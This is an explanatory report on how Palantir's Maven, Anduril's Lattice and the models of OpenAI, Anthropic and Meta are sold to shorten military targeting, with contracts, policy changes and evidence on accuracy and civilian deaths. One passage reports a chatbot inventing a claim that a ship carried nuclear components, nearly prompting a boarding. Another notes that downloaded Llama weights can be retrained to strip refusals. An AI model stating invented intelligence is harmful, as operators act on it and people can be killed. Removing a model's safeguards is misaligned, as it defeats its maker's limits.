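# How Palantir, Anduril and the leading AI labs sell faster military targeting

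## The kill chain and the software sold to shorten it

The kill chain is the military term for the steps of an attack, from spotting a target to checking what the strike did. The usual American list has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing a possible target in surveillance footage or other intelligence, and fixing means getting its coordinates. Staff then track it to keep the coordinates current while others decide what to do. Targeting here means judging whether it is worth hitting and choosing what to hit it with. Engaging means firing, and assessing means checking the damage, after which the process quite often starts again. The attack stops if any step fails, and takes longer if any step is delayed.

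Two American companies, Palantir and Anduril, sell software that shortens this chain. Palantir, a data-integration and analytics firm, supplies the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that military staff use to pick out targets and match them with weapons. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey founded in 2017, makes drones, interceptors and sensors, along with Lattice, the software that connects them. Since 2024, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have also supplied the same customers.

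### Where the time goes

Much of the delay builds up before anyone fires. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more footage than the available analysts could watch, so some of it was never reviewed. The Pentagon (the US defence department) has published no precise figures on this, so CSIS borrows one from a satellite company, Maxar, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the firm's imagery. Most of that imagery would presumably not interest a targeting officer, but cameras still record more than analysts can review.

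Combining the data also took work, because drone video, radar and intercepted signals sat in separate systems with their own formats. Analysts sometimes worked from printouts taken off terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, recalled in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data and 3 per cent analysing it, though those figures are surely rough.

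The last delay comes at the handover, because intelligence staff who have found a target do not necessarily know which aircraft is close enough and has the fuel to reach it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described a process spread over eight or nine systems in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he put the number of systems Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten".

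The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to problems of this kind. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since. The name Maven now covers both the whole programme, including the computer-vision models that recognise objects in imagery, and the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see those detections and act on them. A five-year contract in May 2024 opened the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run American operations, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). By March 2026, every combatant command was using it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

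### One strike through Maven

The Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS summarise, make it possible to follow a single strike through the system.

The process begins with data feeds. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was drawing on 179 separate data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Computer-vision models analyse the live drone and satellite imagery. When a model recognises something of interest, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and the object is added to a map that also shows other intelligence about the area. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward, which is a selling point, but its value depends on how carefully the analyst looks.

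After the find, fix and track steps, the user selects the confirmed object and considers which weapons to use. The same interface contains the positions and limits of friendly forces and the locations of civilians. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could make the strike. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, and sends the order without leaving the program. For the assessment step, the user sees the result through surveillance feeds on the same screen. Throughout the process, staff can question the data in ordinary English using language models, which Palantir connects through its own software layer.

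The demonstration shows decision support, in which software proposes or ranks options and a person decides. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. How close a system comes to full autonomy depends on how many human steps the customer keeps. The demonstration has three: validating the label, choosing the asset and giving the order.

*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, by Rozouvan in the defence publication Janes, reports on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. They said parts of the company's platform allow enough automation that one person approves a target and the software makes every connection from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a military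 data link, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in the UK, told Janes that a human stays in the loop, but that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military" and can be automated as far as the military wants within the law. Some European forces are apparently further along than others. All of this comes from the seller, who has an interest in making the product sound finished, and trials are not combat. Scully's account still matters because, on her description, the customer's rules and the law set the number of human checks, not the software. Without the soldier's approval on the tablet, the system in the ground trials would fit the definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

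### One drone through Lattice

Lattice does a different job, which is clearest in counter-drone defence. The Marine Corps has put an Anduril system at five of its bases. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) describes how an engagement runs.

Radar, cameras and passive sensors watch the airspace around the base. Lattice combines their data so that a radar return and a camera image of the same drone become one moving track on the operator's screen. The track is then judged hostile, though it is unclear from the Marine Corps account whether a person or the software makes that judgement. The operator can respond by non-kinetic means, usually by jamming the drone's radio links, or can launch an Anvil, a small quadcopter that flies itself to the intruder using the track data, but only on a human command. At Yuma Proving Ground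 in Arizona on 10 March 2026, the Anvil destroyed several drones of the two smallest military classes. Until then, the bases had relied only on non-kinetic defences.

Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, has a portable version. *USNORTHCOM C-sUAS Fly-Away Kit Certification* (Ingle, 2025) lists the parts available to the operator: a sensor trailer, two wide-area infrared systems, two jammers, the Anvil launch box and Lattice to run them. An 11-person team took the kit to an air base in North Dakota in October 2025 and engaged more than 100 practice targets over several days, according to *USNORTHCOM counter-small UAS fly-away kit attains operational certification* (Ingle, 2025). Most of the team had no counter-drone background, and they had first seen the equipment about 30 days before. One had spent most of his career loading aircraft, which suggests the interface is easy to learn.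 A Northern Command system has also used jamming against several real drone incursions at a strategic base, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military reveals more details about drone incursions at strategic base* (2026).

Descriptions of the kit again differ on how much the human does. The official caption to a photograph of it describes Anvil as acting when an operator prompts it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *USNORTHCOM's Counter-UAS Fly-Away Kit Achieves Operational Certification* lists interceptors that operate "autonomously to detect, track, shadow and mitigate threats". These can both be true if a person gives one command and the machine does the rest, much as in Palantir's trials.

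Drones put more strain on that one command, however, because they can come in large numbers. In November 2025 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice to control fire in a mobile counter-drone programme. In its announcement, which appears in ASDNews' *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), the company warned of swarms "striking before human decision loops close". It proposes to automate fire control so that a single operator can manage many threats at once, and as evidence it cited a seven-day trial in which the system hit all four targets. Four intercepts are very little evidence of how the system would perform against a swarm of hundreds, and no evidence of how carefully one person can approve each shot when there are dozens.

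### Where the two products meet

Maven is a staff system, typically used at a headquarters to monitor a whole theatre and send orders to forces that belong to someone else. Lattice is a network that moves tracks and commands between sensors and weapons, often in the field and over poor communications links. Its user may be a platoon leader or someone filling in for a gate guard for a week. Anduril also makes much of the hardware that Lattice controls, whereas Palantir mostly sells software.

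The firms compete less than one might expect. The Army is replacing the way its units share data with a programme called Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. Its four layers are transport, data, integration and application, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the data layer, with Palantir as its partner, after Anduril and Lockheed Martin had spent nearly a year developing parallel versions. Anduril and Palantir supply what the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) calls an "edge-to-cloud data mesh", built from Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's data platform, Foundry. It is meant to let a vehicle in the field and a distant data centre work from the same information.

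Palantir and Anduril also work together on TITAN, a mobile ground station that gathers intelligence for targeting. Palantir leads production, and Anduril handles the hardware and shelters (Smith, 2026, *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*).

### The pitch

Anduril argues that a new type of drone may appear before the Army has finished buying the defence against the last one, so it should buy software that can take new parts. "Software is what enables rapid updates," Parks Hughes, the company's managing director for air defence, told reporters in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities*. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, made a similar argument in Anduril's own press release, saying the service "can't wait a year" to connect a new sensor or effector (anything that stops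 the target, such as a gun, jammer or interceptor).

The next claim is that one system should do the work of many. Stanley summed up Maven's path from detection to strike as "all from one system". The case for a single counter-drone system rests on officials' acknowledgement that agencies had bought equipment that could not share data. *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026) quotes the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who said that testing, and then a visit to Ukraine, had convinced him of the need for a common command system. Anduril says NGC2 cuts the time artillery needs to fire by 90 per cent, a figure that *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract* (McMiler, 2026) attributes to the company.

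Palantir and Anduril both try to reassure buyers who worry that "one system" means depending on one supplier. Palantir notes that Maven takes in detections from outside companies and says that its software works with a range of AI models. Anduril went further in October 2026, saying, "No single company should control every element of the Army's command-and-control stack" (quoted in Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

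That is true, but the Pentagon's contract notice describes Lattice as "proprietary" as well as "open-architecture". Other firms may connect their products, but Anduril owns the system they connect to. For example, Vincent (2026) reports in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that at least 20 vendors brought counter-drone equipment to Yuma in September 2026 and had to feed their sensor and targeting data into Lattice to take part. Northern Command was using Lattice as the standard for measuring all of them. A rival can still sell the Army a radar or an interceptor, but it is much harder to see how one would later sell it a replacement for Lattice. The Army maintains that its contract with Anduril will not replace competition on future programmes. Palantir gets some of its business without competition. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M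 in no-bid work*, reported in August on a memo ordering agencies to find uses for the company's software.

Connecting everything has also proved harder in the field than press releases suggested. Army leaders called a July 2026 test of NGC2 in the Mojave a success, but conceded that the hardware had performed badly in the heat. Soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Reporters at the site found troops dealing with a batch of new drones that nobody had yet connected to the network.

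### Ceilings and orders

Headlines about these companies usually give the contract ceiling, which is the most the government may spend, but the amount it has ordered can be far smaller. The extreme case is Anduril's agreement with the Army, which runs for up to ten years and replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements. Its $20 billion ceiling is "not an obligated amount", according to U.S. Army (2026), and Matt Steckman, Anduril's president, called it "an ordering guide". The first order was for $87 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the ceiling.

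| Deal | Ceiling | Orders or firm commitments reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril: Army enterprise contract, March 2026 | $20 billion | $87 million (first order) | U.S. Army; DefenseScoop |
| Anduril: NGC2 data layer, October 2026 | $1.8 billion | $162.8 million (base period) | Lawrence |
| Palantir and Anduril: TITAN, September 2026 | not stated | $192 million (delivery orders) | Smith |
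| Palantir: Maven contract, ceiling raised May 2025 | over $1 billion | not stated | CSIS |

The amounts in the second column can't be meaningfully added together. The Army chose Anduril for NGC2 in June under the $20 billion agreement without naming a price, and it is unclear whether October's $1.8 billion counts against the same total. The TITAN money buys eight vehicles, and $65 million of it goes to Anduril, according to Singsit (2026), in *Anduril wins $65m US Army contract to build TITAN hardware*, which leaves about $127 million for Palantir. The Maven ceiling is also complicated, because the Pentagon added work on the Smart System to that contract only in the autumn of 2025.

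The more important change for Palantir may be in Maven's status. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, with its own continuing line in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A supplier with that status no longer has to win over a new sponsor each year. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, combined. Congress would have to approve the money, and it is unclear how much of it would go to Palantir.

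Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the rise to the war with Iran, which began between those two dates. The figures only partly support this. They imply that the number of users doubled roughly every six months before January and about every eight months after it, so the war added many users but did not speed up the rate of growth. Not every user chooses targets, since the Pentagon is extending the system to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau.

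Allies in NATO already use Maven, and Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price at $300 million.

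## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta began selling to the military

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ruled out most military work in their published usage policies, the contract terms that set out what customers may not do with their models. By December, all three had a way to supply the Pentagon with language models, mostly through Palantir or Anduril. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write and operate other software. To permit work that the old wording ruled out, OpenAI rewrote its policy, Anthropic wrote exceptions into government contracts, and Meta exempted the US government from a ban that it kept in its terms.

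### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Its new policy told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as its example. The weapons ban was, if anything, slightly wider, but the words "military and warfare" were gone. OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

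Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the site that the company still barred everyone, including militaries, from using its technology to make or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

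Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording allowed support for military operations as long as nobody used the model to develop a weapon in the narrow sense. She called that distinction disingenuous, because the command system is part of the weapon. On the narrow reading she objected to, only the "engage" step of the kill chain uses a weapon, so a language model could help with the other five.

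OpenAI's models reached classified systems before OpenAI had its own defence contract, because Microsoft, its main investor, also resells them. Microsoft put GPT-4 on its Top Secret government cloud in May 2024. That August, Microsoft (2024) and Palantir announced that they would run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's government and classified clouds, inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data. Fortune (2024) described a bundle of OpenAI's models with Palantir's "targeting, data-analysis, and action-proposing tools". The two companies described it more mildly, as help with logistics, contracting and action planning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Palantir Aim to Sell AI to US Defense, Spy Agencies* (2024). At that point, agencies still had to decide whether to buy it.

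By October, OpenAI was seeking military customers itself, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). A week later, the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) set out its position the same day. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that AI could help them protect people and "deter adversaries". It said two internal teams would review each proposed use. Its examples were far removed from targeting: defending networks with DARPA, cutting paperwork at the US aid agency, and possibly translation, logistics and the study of civilian harm.

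The partnership with Anduril followed on 4 December. The companies said in their joint release, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, that they would combine OpenAI's models with Lattice to improve defences against drones. They planned to train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations. The models would then pull together urgent data, reduce the workload of human operators and give them a clearer picture of what was in the air. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One, in *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, that operators would be able to assess threats "more quickly and accurately". The companies disclosed no financial terms and promised only to "explore" these uses.

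OpenAI said the deal fitted its rules because it did not involve developing "systems designed to harm others", according to a statement quoted by Futurism. That is a reasonable defence if the target is an uncrewed drone and the model only helps a person understand what the radar shows. It is weaker on property, because Felix's January list of banned uses had included destroying property, with no exception for self-defence, and Anduril's interceptors are made to destroy drones. The release also named crewed aircraft among the threats to American forces, although the joint work was to concentrate on drones.

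### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left its general rules mostly as they were. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), customers could not "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". A separate rule against tracking and targeting people prohibited "battlefield management applications", a phrase that nearly describes Maven.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, kept both rules. The verbs in the weapons rule changed to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute", so the list no longer mentioned using a weapon, though Anthropic still described the rule as a limit on "the design or use of weapons". More importantly, a new clause let Anthropic sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate.

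Anthropic described the exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a post from around the same time. Selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic argued that early warning gives diplomats time to prevent an attack. It said its other restrictions would stay, including those on weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

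This line is hard to maintain because the first steps of the kill chain are intelligence work. When an analyst locates an artillery battery, the customer can use the location to warn people or to strike the battery. Anthropic's exceptions were also harder for outsiders to follow than OpenAI's rewrite, because they were written into individual contracts, while anyone could compare OpenAI's old policy page with the new one.

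In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AIP. The platform ran on Amazon's cloud at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security tier for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. The companies said Claude could process large amounts of complex data, spot patterns and trends, review and prepare documents, and help officials decide in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, cited an insurance company that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and promised the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage".

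The announcement does not mention targeting, but "time-sensitive situations" could easily include it, and the companies did not say which of Anthropic's contractual exceptions applied. An insurer's paperwork is also a poor guide to how the software would perform in a wartime headquarters, where data may be incomplete and an opponent may be trying to deceive it.

The range of permitted work kept growing. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for customers who handle classified information, and expected them to use it for "operational support and strategic planning" as well as intelligence (The Washington Times, 2025). That October, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a plan to let the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov as long as a human stayed in the loop. Axios' source said the military had until then used Claude only for tasks like analysing cyber threats.

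### Meta

Meta's case is different because it publishes its Llama models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download them and run the models on their own machines. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

Chinese military researchers had used Llama anyway. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on 1 November 2024, described a paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's main research academy. The researchers had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions, and hoped to try it later on strategic planning and command decisions. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized".

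The paper is better evidence of interest than of capability. The researchers adapted the model with only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". They did not explain how they measured its performance or say whether anyone had put it into service. Pomfret and Pang found a second paper, from a state aircraft maker, that described using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare jamming strategies.

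Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Meta would have needed more than three days to arrange 14 partnerships, so the report probably didn't cause the decision, though it may have affected the timing. According to *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, a New York Times account published in Deccan Herald, Meta executives already feared harsh regulation of open models, and the Reuters report heightened those fears.

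Most of Clegg's examples were mundane, like helping mechanics search aircraft maintenance documents. The exception was Scale AI, a data and software contractor that was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". That use is closer to targeting than anything OpenAI or Anthropic named in their own announcements that year.

Meta did not change the policy's wording. It treated the government's access as an exception and repeated the military ban in its terms for Llama 4, released in 2025, so the terms alone appear to prohibit the Pentagon's use. In September 2025, Meta extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand were already included.

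Meta probably can't enforce the ban against anyone else. A lab that hosts its own model can read or filter requests and close accounts. But once someone has downloaded the weights, their requests never pass through Meta's computers, and Meta can't take the copy back. The user can also retrain the model, which may remove any refusals Meta built into it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, made a similar point in a commentary on ChatBIT. Meta's remaining option is to threaten legal action, which would do little to deter a foreign army.

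Meta advertises to allied governments the same features that prevent enforcement. Kaplan told them they could adapt Llama with their own secret data, run it on classified systems without sending anything to an outside AI company, and put it on devices in the field. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which covers classified work from 2026, limits the models to the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own checks. This is partly because a model on a device could end up in an autonomous weapon.

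### What a language model adds to targeting software

Maven's computer-vision models were in use before any of these deals. They produce a long list of detections, each with a label, a place and a time. A language model lets an officer search the list by asking a question, such as which launchers near a certain town have moved since yesterday. The model turns the question into a database search and uses the results to write an answer. Without it, the officer needs to know how to build the search or find someone who does.

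The same method can find patterns that no single image shows. For example, a model that searches thousands of detections alongside written reports may find that trucks have gathered at three depots on the same nights. It can also draft documents, such as a summary of overnight reporting or the paperwork for a proposed target, and courses of action, the military term for alternative plans that staff present to a commander.

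The evidence for these functions is uneven. The Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven show staff questioning data in ordinary English. Anthropic and Palantir included pattern-finding and document work among the uses they announced, and Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, confirmed that the Pentagon uses Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. The public record on courses of action is thinner and consists mostly of general phrases like "action planning". The Maven demonstration also shows aircraft being ranked, but comparing their distance and fuel is a calculation that doesn't require a language model.

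Much of the popular picture of a chatbot planning strikes comes from a video that Palantir released in April 2023 to promote AIP. In its invented scenario, an operator learns that enemy armour is gathering near friendly troops, asks the chatbot what kind of unit it might be and sends a drone to look. The operator then asks for three ways to attack. The software suggests an aircraft, long-range artillery or a ground team, and passes the options to a commander. The video came out months before the first of the policy changes described above. It shows what Palantir planned to sell and is not evidence that any military worked this way at the time.

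Language models also bring a new kind of mistake, because they sometimes state things that are false. An analyst can check a yellow box on a screen by looking at what is inside it, but a fluent paragraph that draws on 4,000 detections is much harder to check.

### The $200 million agreements and the reasons for selling

In 2025 the Pentagon began buying from the labs directly. OpenAI went first, in June, with a one-year contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", according to McKay, in *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government*. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI's policy had still banned use for "military and warfare". Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* reported that this was the company's first formal Pentagon contract and that possible uses ranged from military healthcare to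 cyber defence.

In July the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with the same ceiling. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* confirms the figure for its own agreement. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, each agreement would be worth less than a fifth of Maven's. Meta was not among the four companies, but the Pentagon can download Llama without such a contract.

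The labs publicly justified their military work mainly by citing rivalry with China and the defence of democracy. Anduril and OpenAI warned that the United States could lose the technological edge its security depends on. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote during its 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon that AI was needed to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". Clegg argued that an open model would become the global standard, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one.

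The China argument is most awkward for Meta because both the United States and China can use its models. Its best reply is that China would have managed without Llama. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, made a similar point when he told Reuters he didn't see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar." If Hannas is right, Meta's openness did the United States little harm, but withholding Llama would also have done little to protect an American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic can make the argument more consistently because they keep their weights private, although it still depends on the Pentagon gaining something useful from their models.

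The labs barely mention revenue in their explanations. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a news report as saying that AI companies were seeking defence customers for "strategic and fiscal reasons". That was the reporter's interpretation, but it is probably right, since companies rarely cite money in a press release about national security. Meta's financial interest was less direct because it gives Llama away. It stood to gain wider use of its models and, perhaps, a government with a reason not to restrict them.

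## Does faster targeting work, and what does it cost?

The companies' reasons for selling to the military assume that their products help it fight. Most of the public evidence concerns speed, meaning how many targets staff can process in a day and how few people they need. Nearly all of it comes from the Pentagon and its suppliers. There is much less evidence on how often the targets are correct.

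### The arguments for and against speed

Some targets stay in place only briefly. A crew can launch a missile from a truck and drive away, so an air force that takes an hour to find the truck, approve the strike and pick an aircraft will hit an empty field. Speed may also deter attacks, because a commander who expects to lose his launchers as soon as he uses them has less reason to use them. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks an enemy decided against.

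Software could also save labour. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in March 2026 that AI had made the Iran campaign "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). He called targeting a "very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". If software collects and copies information, people should have more time for judgement.

The claim most likely to win over critics is that better software could spare civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described Palantir's "focus on civilian protection" in November and linked it to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Software can compare a target's file with newer images or public maps much faster than a person can. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that an automatic check against services like Google Maps would flag oddities for a person to examine. CSIS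 says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it supports this with productivity figures and gives no error rates.

Critics reply that software makes targets easier to produce but not necessarily easier to check, so the list grows faster than people can review it. They also worry about automation bias, the tendency to stop questioning a machine that is usually right. And a fast system acts on bad data as quickly as on good data. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, accept an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

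Both sides could be right about the same system. They disagree mostly about whether checking keeps up as the number of targets grows, and most published figures don't measure that.

### Where the productivity figures come from

The best-known figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran with Maven in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the corps, with about 20 people, could match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. A targeting cell is the staff who turn intelligence into approved targets and match them with weapons.

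That would be a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. In an exercise, a wrong target kills nobody and the enemy partly follows a script. The two cells also operated about 20 years apart, so some of the gain presumably comes from better sensors and networks. The quoted passage is good evidence that a small team can run the process, but it gives no error rate for either cell, so it is weak evidence that a small team can be as careful as a large one.

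The tenfold and fivefold gains that supporters cite rest on weaker evidence. They come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced computer-vision models for Maven. The official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took ten hours would take 12 minutes. It is unclear which job the official had in mind or whether anyone timed it. CSIS also uses the word "tenfold", but for the number of targets American forces can strike in a day, so its claim doesn't corroborate the official's.

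Lattice made four kills in four attempts during Anduril's seven-day trial at Yuma. The company says its engineers also connected an unfamiliar sensor and interceptor within hours, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*. A mediocre system could also score four out of four. If the true chance of a kill were about 47 per cent, four in a row would still happen about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the trial can't rule out a rate that low by the usual statistical standard (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). Anduril would need 59 kills without a miss to show, by the same standard, that Lattice succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. Even then, the result would apply only to drones and conditions like those in the trial.

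### A thousand targets in a day

Maven's largest test has been the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

The numbers show that the United States can sustain bombing on this scale with Maven in use, but not how much of the pace is due to Maven, because the supply of aircraft and missiles limits it too. Planners can also prepare an opening attack well in advance. At least one of the first day's targets had been in American databases for years, and many others were probably fixed sites of the same sort. Hitting a thousand such sites is weak evidence of how quickly staff can deal with a launcher that appeared ten minutes ago. After the first day,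 the average fell to about 320 targets a day, as would be expected if commanders began with a prepared list, though there could be other reasons.

If 20 reviewers, the number of people in the Scarlet Dragon cell, were on duty at all times, they would have roughly 29 person-minutes to check each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours (20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes in total). If two reviewers had to agree on every target, each would have less than 15 minutes per target. At the later average of 320 targets a day, the same team would have about 90 person-minutes per target.

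The number of reviewers is not public and may have been far higher than 20. Reviewers may also have spent weeks on targets chosen before the war. Still, doubling the reviewers or halving the targets would double the time available for each target. Software that builds the list faster doesn't give reviewers more time per target unless it also does some of the checking.

### How well the machine sees, and how well people check it

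The only hard numbers on recognition are old. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited after the war began, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The models have had more than two years to improve, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven today. Camouflage is still a problem. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets, not more", because Russian forces hide them.

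How much these errors matter depends on how carefully an analyst checks each label, and careful checking can make a mediocre model usable. Suppose 400 of 1,000 detections are wrong. If an analyst judges each one afresh and is right 84 per cent of the time, 64 of the wrong labels get through, compared with all 400 if the analyst approves whatever appears on the screen. These figures are only an illustration, since the Pentagon's test may not have measured quite the same judgement.

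The public cases show that people defer to AI, but not how often they do. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship.

A useful detection can still lead to disputed deaths. In October 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) identifies the people inside as three farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released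 the results of a second review. The dispute is over who was in the vehicle, which an object detector can't determine.

Shabibi also compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after the Pentagon introduced Maven there in December 2017. The data come from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the numbers:

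| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

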